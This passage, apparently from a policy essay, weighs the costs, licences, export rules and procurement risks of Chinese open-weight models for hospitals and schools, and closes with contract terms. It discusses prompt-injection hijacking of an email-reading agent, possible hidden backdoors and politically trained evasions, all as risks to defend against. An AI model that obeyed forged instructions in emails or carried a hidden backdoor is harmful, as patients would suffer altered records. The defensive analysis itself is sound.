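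The 2025 finding is out of date. When CAISI repeated the exercise with DeepSeek V4 Pro, only GPT-5.4 mini was close enough in both ability and price to serve as the American comparison. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

The range is wide because DeepSeek charged more for input and OpenAI charged more for output. DeepSeek's price was $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's was $0.75 and $4.50. To summarize a 1,500-token clinic letter in 300 tokens, DeepSeek would charge about 0.37 cents and OpenAI about 0.25 cents, or about a third less. If each model first wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning, DeepSeek would be cheaper, at about 3.8 cents compared with 4.7 cents for OpenAI.

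For a hospital with 2,000 letters a day, that first comparison comes to roughly $7 a day against $5. This difference should not decide the choice, since the clinicians' time spent testing the model costs far more. DeepSeek's price is also for its own service, which is the one route a hospital should not use for patients' letters.

A hospital that hosts a model itself would pay about $22,000 to keep a suitable chip running all year, assuming the chip rents for $2.50 an hour. OpenAI would charge about $1,800 for those letters. The hospital pays for the chip even when it is idle, so unless it has a lot of work for the model, it is paying for privacy and control rather than saving money. Qwen and Gemma are both free to download and need the same chip, so choosing Qwen, the Chinese model, saves nothing on hardware.

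According to Tech Policy Press, the hardware needed to run the most capable open models at full capacity costs millions of dollars. Most single hospitals therefore can't afford to run the open-weight models closest in capability to the best American models on their own hardware, but they could rent access from a cloud company or share a server with others.

### Do the licences expose users to Chinese law?

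Some licences for Chinese models bind companies to contracts shaped by Chinese regulation, but the most common ones do not. Seth Hays, the CEPA writer who criticised Tencent's content rules, is therefore wrong to make this claim about Chinese models in general.

| Licence | Examples | Law and courts named | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek's R1 and later main models; GLM | None | Keep the copyright notice |
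| Apache 2.0 | Most Qwen models; gpt-oss; Gemma 4 | None | Keep notices and mark changes |
| DeepSeek's original model licence | The first V3, from December 2024 | China; courts in Hangzhou | A list of banned uses |
| Alibaba's own Qwen licence | Qwen2.5-72B | China; courts in Hangzhou | Permission needed above 100 million monthly users |
| Tencent's community licence | Hunyuan models | Hong Kong | Content rules; not valid in the EU, UK or South Korea |
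| Meta's Llama 4 licence | Llama 4 | California | Not granted to organisations based in the EU |

The MIT licence is 166 words long, by Hays's count, and a hospital meets its only condition by keeping the notice. It is hard to see what a dispute would be about, but if one arose, a court would use its own rules to decide which country's law applied, and could conceivably choose that of the developer's home country.

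Hays's other main example is DeepSeek V3, whose licence leaves out a common ban on using AI in policing and asylum decisions. He may be right that this reflects the developer's politics, but the omission doesn't require users to do anything. A European police force would still have to obey the AI Act. DeepSeek moved V3 to the MIT licence in March 2025.

If a licence were under Chinese law, a judge in Hangzhou would interpret the contract, and the developer would then have to persuade an English court to enforce the judgment against a hospital in Leeds. The licence would not make the hospital subject to Chinese censorship rules, but the prospect of such a dispute is a good reason for a public body to choose one of the many models that avoid it. Tencent's licence does not permit British or European hospitals to use the models it covers at all.

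More recently, developers have begun setting commercial terms for companies that host their models. Sharma notes that Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, and Tech Policy Press reports that Alibaba now seeks a share of outside hosts' revenue from its largest Qwen 3.8 model. A hospital running its own copy is unlikely to count as such a host. But if it rents the model from a cloud company, it should ask whether that company has the required agreement, since a licence dispute could end the service.

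### Beijing's draft limits on exports

Chinese officials and scholars debated for much of 2026 how freely developers should release their best models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a proposal made in May at a roundtable of China's highest court. Under the proposal, ordinary open models would need only a filing, frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment, and the most sensitive models would mostly stay closed. By July the commerce ministry had been meeting with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai for a month about limiting foreign access to top models, according to a Reuters report that The News International summarised.

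A draft that followed on 16 October would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reports the thresholds for large models as explained by an account linked to the state broadcaster: more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. The draft would also restrict exports of any model trained on what China classes as "important data" and ban exports of those trained on "core data".

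Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is above the size limit, while a model that fits on one chip is far below it. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, so a model with 27 billion parameters would need more than 600 trillion tokens to reach the limit of 10²⁶ calculations. That is about 17 times what Alibaba reported using for Qwen3. The effect of the data rule is harder to predict, because a Chinese medical model of any size might fall under it if trained on large collections of hospital records.

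The proposed controls would not cover models already released and would simplify licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The effect has been mild so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reportedly completed registration for open release within a week. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai's next model was available to download while the draft was pending. The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final rules appear to have followed by early December.

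The draft controls do not restrict access through apps and APIs. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that Beijing wants more oversight when the technology moves to servers abroad. The controls could therefore restrict the option that better protects a hospital's patients, downloaded weights that keep their letters in the building, but not the service that sends those letters to China.

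Developers may also close their models for business reasons. Alibaba kept the strongest Qwen 3.6 model for its own paid service before returning to open release with Qwen 3.8, and ByteDance has never opened its main Doubao models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* advises readers to stop assuming that every future release will be open. That seems right, and the same caution is sensible with American developers, who Sharma thinks treat open models as a side project.

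### What a buyer keeps if the releases stop

The hospital would keep the model file, its licence, any fine-tuning it had done and all its test results. It would lose the developer's future versions and any fixes in them. It would lose little support, since a hospital that downloads a free model seldom has any. Any support contract with a local company would continue.

How much this matters depends on the job. A summariser last updated in December 2026 should still be able to shorten a letter in 2029. It would have no information about drugs approved in the meantime, but the hospital could supply a current drug list with each request. The serving software is a more tedious problem, because its makers may stop supporting old models in new versions. The hospital would then have to choose between keeping the model it has tested and installing the latest security fixes.

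An agent that reads email would become outdated much faster. Attackers can keep looking for ways to hijack a model that never changes, and the developer is no longer supplying new versions that might have been trained to resist them.

### The case for holding foreign weights

Supporters of adoption first point out that a provider can withdraw a closed service. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time with no specific explanation of the security concern, and the company complied the same day. Its other models stayed available, so a hospital using an older Claude model would have been unaffected, but it could not have known in advance which models were safe from such an order.

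A model's terms of use can also change. Anthropic required Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. A hospital whose agreements promised patients that no outside company would keep their records would have had to avoid the model or change that promise.

Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open weights give a government more control than any vendor's service, because nobody can withdraw them. Two Chinese scholars cited by Cheung and Wang make the same argument about American models. They point out that relying on a foreign closed model sends data abroad, prevents oversight and leaves users open to being cut off, and that a domestic closed model solves only the first two problems. These concerns would also apply to a health minister in Paris or Nairobi considering a closed Chinese model.

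A country that cannot afford to train a frontier model can adapt an open-weight one, as Singapore's national AI programme did with Qwen. Local companies can then build tools in the country's own languages, and the country has leverage when an American provider raises its prices. A buyer that rejects the best free models for fear of a backdoor nobody has found would give up these benefits for protection that isolating the server already largely provides.

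These arguments favour open weights in general rather than Chinese models in particular. Gemma running on a hospital's own server is as hard to withdraw as a Chinese model. Chinese models have the advantage where they are clearly better at the task or in the language needed, or where a country trusts the US government no more than the Chinese one. Grogan writes about governments, which can pay for engineers and data centres, but a rural school gains little sovereignty from owning a server if it cannot keep it running.

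### The case against depending on them

Opponents reply that a buyer who controls the weights controls only a small part of the system. Sharma describes how Alibaba gives Qwen away partly to bring customers to its cloud business, and how DeepSeek designed a number format for the next generation of Chinese chips. A health ministry that starts with free weights could end up with staff, tools and hardware that work best with one country's products.

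Sharma cites Ethiopia's telecoms network as a warning. In 2006, ZTE offered the country $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit to build a national network, without the demands for economic reform that came with Western money. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, so the deal was not a bad one. But Ethiopia lost so much leverage that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some.

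Some people in China hope for this kind of influence. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing quoted by Cheung and Wang, expects countries that adopt the models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. Although this is one professor's hope rather than a policy, a school whose AI history tutor avoids discussing Tiananmen has already accepted one of those norms.

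The choice also affects local suppliers. A European company that trains its own models has to recover the cost, which is hard when a good substitute is free. If hospitals and schools all take the substitute, the local developer may close or give up on training, and the country will have no alternative when the free releases stop. Public buyers matter to local developers because they are large, steady customers.

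The argument is sound within limits, but free models from Google and OpenAI harm Mistral just as much. It also applies only to companies that train base models. Companies that build products on those models gain from free weights, and judging by the Korean figures, there are far more of them. A health service that wanted to keep a domestic developer in business would have to deliberately pay for that developer's model and accept that it might be weaker than the alternatives.

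Developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models have limited their dependence by deliberately building on both American and Chinese base models. A hospital can do something similar on a small scale by keeping a second model tested and ready to use.

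## How can a health or school system reach a decision?

A buyer can decide in five steps. It checks whether the law bars the model, finds out which base model the product uses and where it runs, grades the intended use, compares the model with the best alternative, and then refuses it, accepts it with conditions or accepts it outright. People arguing over Chinese models often skip the third step, asking whether Qwen is safe without specifying the intended use.

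### Before any testing

The legal check comes first because it is cheap and can settle the matter, but a buyer has to do it twice. A hospital's lawyer can say at the start which bans and data laws apply to the institution. Whether those rules cover a particular product may depend on its base model, so the lawyer has to check again once the supplier has named that model.

Australia has a standard method for assessing foreign suppliers. Pollock (2025), in *Compliance with foreign ownership guidance now mandatory for fed gov tech procurement*, reports that federal bodies must use it when they buy technology that handles official information. They use it to identify the risk from a foreign vendor, assess that risk and choose mitigations. Its main benefit is that two agencies considering the same company should at least ask the same questions.

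But the method is designed for vendors, and a hospital that downloads Qwen for free has no vendor. In the second step, the buyer therefore has to record the base model and its exact version, the name of anyone who adapted it, and the location and operator of the servers, as well as any company name. If a supplier will not provide these details, the buyer can end the assessment at that step.

### What suppliers put in questionnaires

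A health or school system can ask the supplier for this information on a form. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, uses a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people from suppliers and public agencies.

On training data, 22 of the 39 FactSheets got the lowest of three marks, meaning they contained little or no relevant information. One supplier wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one FactSheets included no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. Another supplier reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but did not describe the test. The suppliers did best at explaining what their products were for, which a buyer usually knows already.

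Some of this was marketing, since the coalition publishes many completed FactSheets in a searchable registry and several suppliers saw theirs as a way to attract customers. They also worried that competitors could get technical details through public records requests. Others could not have answered in full because they had built their products on another company's model and had never seen its training data.

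That last problem applies to open-weight models. A company that sells a note-taking tool based on Qwen cannot describe Alibaba's training data, but it knows which model file it runs. A buyer will learn more by asking for specific facts it can check, such as the model's name, version and checksum. Some interviewees suggested a standard list of common base models to choose from, which would also help a school that does not know what to ask.

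Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation and relying on audits, pilots and tests for the technical assessment. They scored how much suppliers disclosed, not whether it was true, so suppliers' actual transparency could be worse than their scores. It could also be better in a hospital tender, where answers can be confidential and the contract can make them binding. The study did not compare the disclosures it scored with the answers suppliers give in tenders.

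### Grading the use

In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer governments a broader framework, shaped partly by their work on the publicly funded models SEA-LION and Apertus. They start from the intended use and recommend more logging, human oversight and outside auditing as the risk rises. For a foreign open-weight model, it helps to divide that risk into four parts.

A health or school system can consider three factors when deciding whether to use a model. The first is the harm an error could do, both to one person and across everyone who uses the tool. The second is what the model can read, change and send out. The third is whether a person would notice a fault in time, which is difficult when the fault is an omission, such as a patient's allergy missing from the page.

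The fourth is how fast the buyer could replace the model. The law firm Baker McKenzie advises companies to keep a map of their AI systems that shows "which business processes would fail if model ABC became unavailable". A hospital could also record how long it would take to test a substitute and whether staff could do the work by hand in the meantime.

For each bad grade, the buyer should name a condition that would fix it, and refuse the tool if the buyer cannot think of one. The buyer should not add the four grades together, because three good grades could hide a serious risk in the fourth, such as a tool being able to email patient records to strangers. Most tools would need at least one condition, though a tool that only rewords canteen menus might need none.

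A health or school system should compare a foreign open-weight model with the alternatives, including a domestic model, a closed service and no AI. A risk that is equal across models should not affect the choice between them. For instance, Qwen and Gemma can both leave out a patient's allergy. This is a reason against using either model, but it is a reason to choose Gemma over Qwen only if Qwen makes the error more often.

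Refusing a tool has risks too. Lu and colleagues point out that people may ignore the system their government provides and use something else. If a hospital rejects a sealed Qwen server and offers nothing in its place, some of its doctors will paste letters into a chatbot on their phones.

### Three invented cases

The hospitals and the school in these cases do not exist, but the models do.

An English hospital wants to use Qwen3.8-27B to draft discharge letters, which a doctor would check and sign. The model would run on a server with no outside connection. No British ban applies, and the hospital has downloaded the official weights itself.

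Access is not a problem, because the model can only read the notes it is given and return text. The possible harm is serious, however, and the doctor's check is less reliable than it seems. Doctors reading a fluent letter are more likely to notice a wrong statement than a missing one. In the intensive-care experiment, the trainees who consulted R1 did no better than R1 alone. The hospital can remove the worst of this risk by having ordinary software copy allergies and current medicines from the patient's record into the letter, so the model never handles them.

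The best alternative is Gemma 4 31B, which runs on the same chip as Qwen. The hospital tests both models on 3,000 letters. If Qwen made 5 serious errors and Gemma made 15, the hospital would have a reason to choose Qwen, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much only about 4% of the time by chance. If the results were close, it should choose Gemma, because it would have to repeat the work if it chose Qwen and Britain later banned Chinese models. Either way, the tool is acceptable with conditions.

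**The inbox agent.** A hospital group wants GLM-5.2 to read a clinic's email, reply to patients and update their records. It chose the model because none of the publicly available attacks in CAISI's test hijacked it.

This use scores badly on all four counts. Like the cardiology agent, it reads messages from strangers, has access to private records and can send email. It can also write to the record, so a message forged to look like a family doctor's could change a dose, and other staff would act on the new dose for months. Nobody would check each routine update. Replacing the agent would be slow if the group had moved its clerks to other work. The agent can't be isolated, because it needs email to do its job.

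The group should refuse this design whichever country the model comes from. GLM-5.2's test result is a reason to prefer it to a weaker model, but no model has performed well enough to justify these permissions. Lu and colleagues suggest human approval and audit for agents, and the group could redesign the tool to include both. The model would read each email and fill in a short form with the patient's number, the type of request and a proposed action. A clerk would approve the form, and ordinary software would carry out the action.

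Approval reduces the saving. Checking 600 emails a day at 20 seconds each would take a clerk 3 hours and 20 minutes, and after a few weeks the clerk may start approving everything. The group could add a few fake referrals each week to see whether anyone catches them. It should then compare models again, mainly on how well they resist hijacking. A closed American service might be the best choice, provided the group can agree acceptable terms for patient data.

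A school wants an AI history tutor for pupils who work in English or Chinese. The local supplier first says its model is proprietary. When the school threatens to walk away, the supplier says it is Kimi K2 Thinking, rented from a British cloud company.

The tutor has access to almost nothing, and the school could drop it between terms. One bad answer does limited harm, although every pupil who asks the same question may get it. The tutor's bad grade is for how easily the school would notice faults, especially in Chinese answers, which the pupils' teacher may not be able to read. Isolating the server would not make faults easier to notice.

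The school tests Kimi and two other models with the same history questions in both languages. The supplier could also have the tutor answer from passages the teachers choose. The school would need to test that version too, because a model trained to avoid a subject may skip the relevant passage.

If Kimi does well in English and badly in Chinese, it would be fairer to switch the tutor off for everyone during the unit on modern China than to offer it only in English, which would leave the Chinese-speaking pupils with less help than their classmates. All pupils could still use it for the rest of the course.

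Lu and colleagues warn that governments relying on another party's model may lose control over how it treats history and national identity. They see owning a model as a way to keep its answers consistent with national norms. A history teacher might be wary of this, because a ministry that tunes an AI tutor to national norms is doing a milder version of what Beijing requires.

| | Discharge letters | Inbox agent | History tutor |
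|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from an error | Severe for one patient | Severe, and it persists in the record | Small for each pupil, but widely repeated |
| Access | Notes in, text out | Private records, strangers' emails, sending and writing | Pupils' questions only |
| Would a person notice? | Often, but not omissions | Rarely | Hardly ever in Chinese |
| Replacement | Weeks of testing | Slow once the clerks have moved | Between terms |
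| Does isolation help? | A great deal | It would stop the agent working | No |
| Decision | Accept with conditions | Refuse, then redesign | Accept, except for modern China |

The model's origin matters most in the third case, where political training affects the product directly, and hardly matters in the second, because that design is unsafe with any model.

### A break-even sum

A finance director will want to know how likely a fault must be to cancel out a model's savings. If a model saves a hospital £400,000 a year and a hidden fault would cost it £40 million, the expected yearly gain is £400,000 − *p* × £40 million, where *p* is the added probability of that fault in any one year. The gain falls to zero when *p* is 1%. If isolating the server cuts the loss to £4 million, the break-even probability rises to 10%.

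These figures compare Qwen with using no AI. If Gemma would save £380,000, Qwen would save the hospital only another £20,000. The added probability then means Qwen's extra risk compared with Gemma, and the break-even point drops to 0.05%, or 0.5% with isolation, which makes Qwen much harder to justify.

Nobody can determine the true value of *p*. There is no public case of a deliberate backdoor in a released Chinese model, so *p* cannot be estimated from past cases, and no available test can rule a backdoor out. The probability also depends on choices that officials and employees in China have yet to make, and on how attackers respond to the hospital's defences. An expert's estimate of 0.3% is therefore an opinion, despite its apparent precision.

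The hospital can still use the sum to ask how high the risk would have to be to change its decision. Probably nobody on the board believes that a sealed letter-drafting tool has a 10% chance each year of causing a £4 million disaster through a hidden fault, so the case for Qwen over no AI looks sound. But nobody could show that Qwen's extra risk over Gemma is below 0.5%, so £20,000 a year is a poor reason to choose Qwen over Gemma.

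The hospital can use the same arithmetic to value precautions. If isolation costs £50,000 a year, the net saving is £350,000 and the break-even probability is 8.75%. That is a little below the 10% it would be if isolation were free, but far above the 1% without isolation.

A hospital should treat the break-even point as an upper limit on risk. A 10% chance of harm each year comes to 41% over a five-year contract, which no sensible board would accept even if the expected savings equalled the expected losses. The calculation also weighs injuries to patients against saved salaries, although the hospital receives the savings and the patients suffer most of the harm.

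### Contract terms and operating conditions

| Condition | What the contract should require of a supplier | What the buyer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of the base model | Name, version and checksum, who adapted it, and which models wrote its training examples | Check that the file in use matches |
| Fixed version | No change without notice, and access to the old and new versions side by side | Keep a copy of the approved version where the licence allows |
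| Network isolation | A list of every outside connection, and no remote access without permission | Block everything else, then test the block |
| Logging | Technical records only, without patients' or pupils' text | Keep prompts, answers and version numbers under its own control, for a set period |
| Retesting | The buyer's right to run its own tests and suspend the tool | Repeat the tests after any change to the model, instructions, tools or filters |
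| Exit plan | Data export in an open format, certified deletion and help with the move | Keep a second model tested, and rehearse a day without either |

A hospital that downloads the weights itself has no supplier to hold to the terms in the middle column, so it should adopt them as internal policy and name a person responsible for each one.

The American GSA clause offers wording for several of these terms. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes a draft that required suppliers to give 30 days' notice before replacing a model, and access to the successor during that time. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy both requirements from the final clause. A hospital that receives notice without access cannot test the new model before losing the old one.

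Suppliers must also report within seven days any material change that significantly weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful, as Will explains. The government can run its own automated tests and suspend use at any time. The draft did not require it to reveal its test questions. A hospital should keep its test letters private too, so that a supplier cannot tune the product to pass the test.

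If a buyer terminates for cause, the GSA clause caps what the supplier owes for removing the system at 25% of the order's value. On a £40,000 order, the cap would be £10,000. If a clinician's time costs £65 an hour, the 150 hours needed to check a replacement would cost £9,750, nearly the whole amount. A buyer with several tools that run on one model should ask for a higher cap.

In audit logging, privacy can conflict with the need to investigate errors. The GSA draft protected privacy by calling for logs that recorded activity without capturing the government's data, but a hospital investigating a wrong dose needs to see the model's inputs and outputs. The hospital can keep the full text itself, restrict access to it, set a date for deleting it, and give the supplier only times and error codes.

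Australia has gone further than most countries in writing standard terms about foreign control. The Department of Home Affairs' *Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence (FOCI)* offers optional clauses for tendering, contracting and managing a contract, and agencies choose among them according to the risk. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has a separate template for AI contracts, but it has said that clauses for models on a buyer's own premises will come later. A hospital that hosts its own model therefore has fewer standard clauses to use than one that buys a cloud service, even though self-hosting protects patients' data better.

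### What a national body should decide

A single school cannot assess China's intelligence law, and it lacks GSA's power to make suppliers accept its terms. A national body should decide whether to bar a developer and run the shared audits of widely used releases. It should also write the standard contract terms, so that suppliers do not negotiate weaker ones with individual schools.

Writing test questions is another job for a national body, especially in smaller languages. According to Lu and colleagues, the SEA-LION team found no good tests for Lao or Khmer and had to help create them. A Welsh health board or a school with Chinese-speaking pupils has a similar problem on a smaller scale, and it makes little sense for each to write its own questions and hire its own markers.

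Only a national body can see how many institutions depend on the same model. If 100 hospitals run the same model file without isolation, the £40 million fault could hit all of them in the same year and cost £4 billion. This shared risk would not change any hospital's own break-even calculation. Lu and colleagues advise governments to spread their reliance across suppliers. A health service could do this by limiting the share of hospitals that use any one model for critical work.

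Hospitals and schools should keep the decisions that depend on knowing the work, such as what a tool may read, who checks its output and whether the tool is any good. They should also be able to switch a tool off the same day without asking permission.
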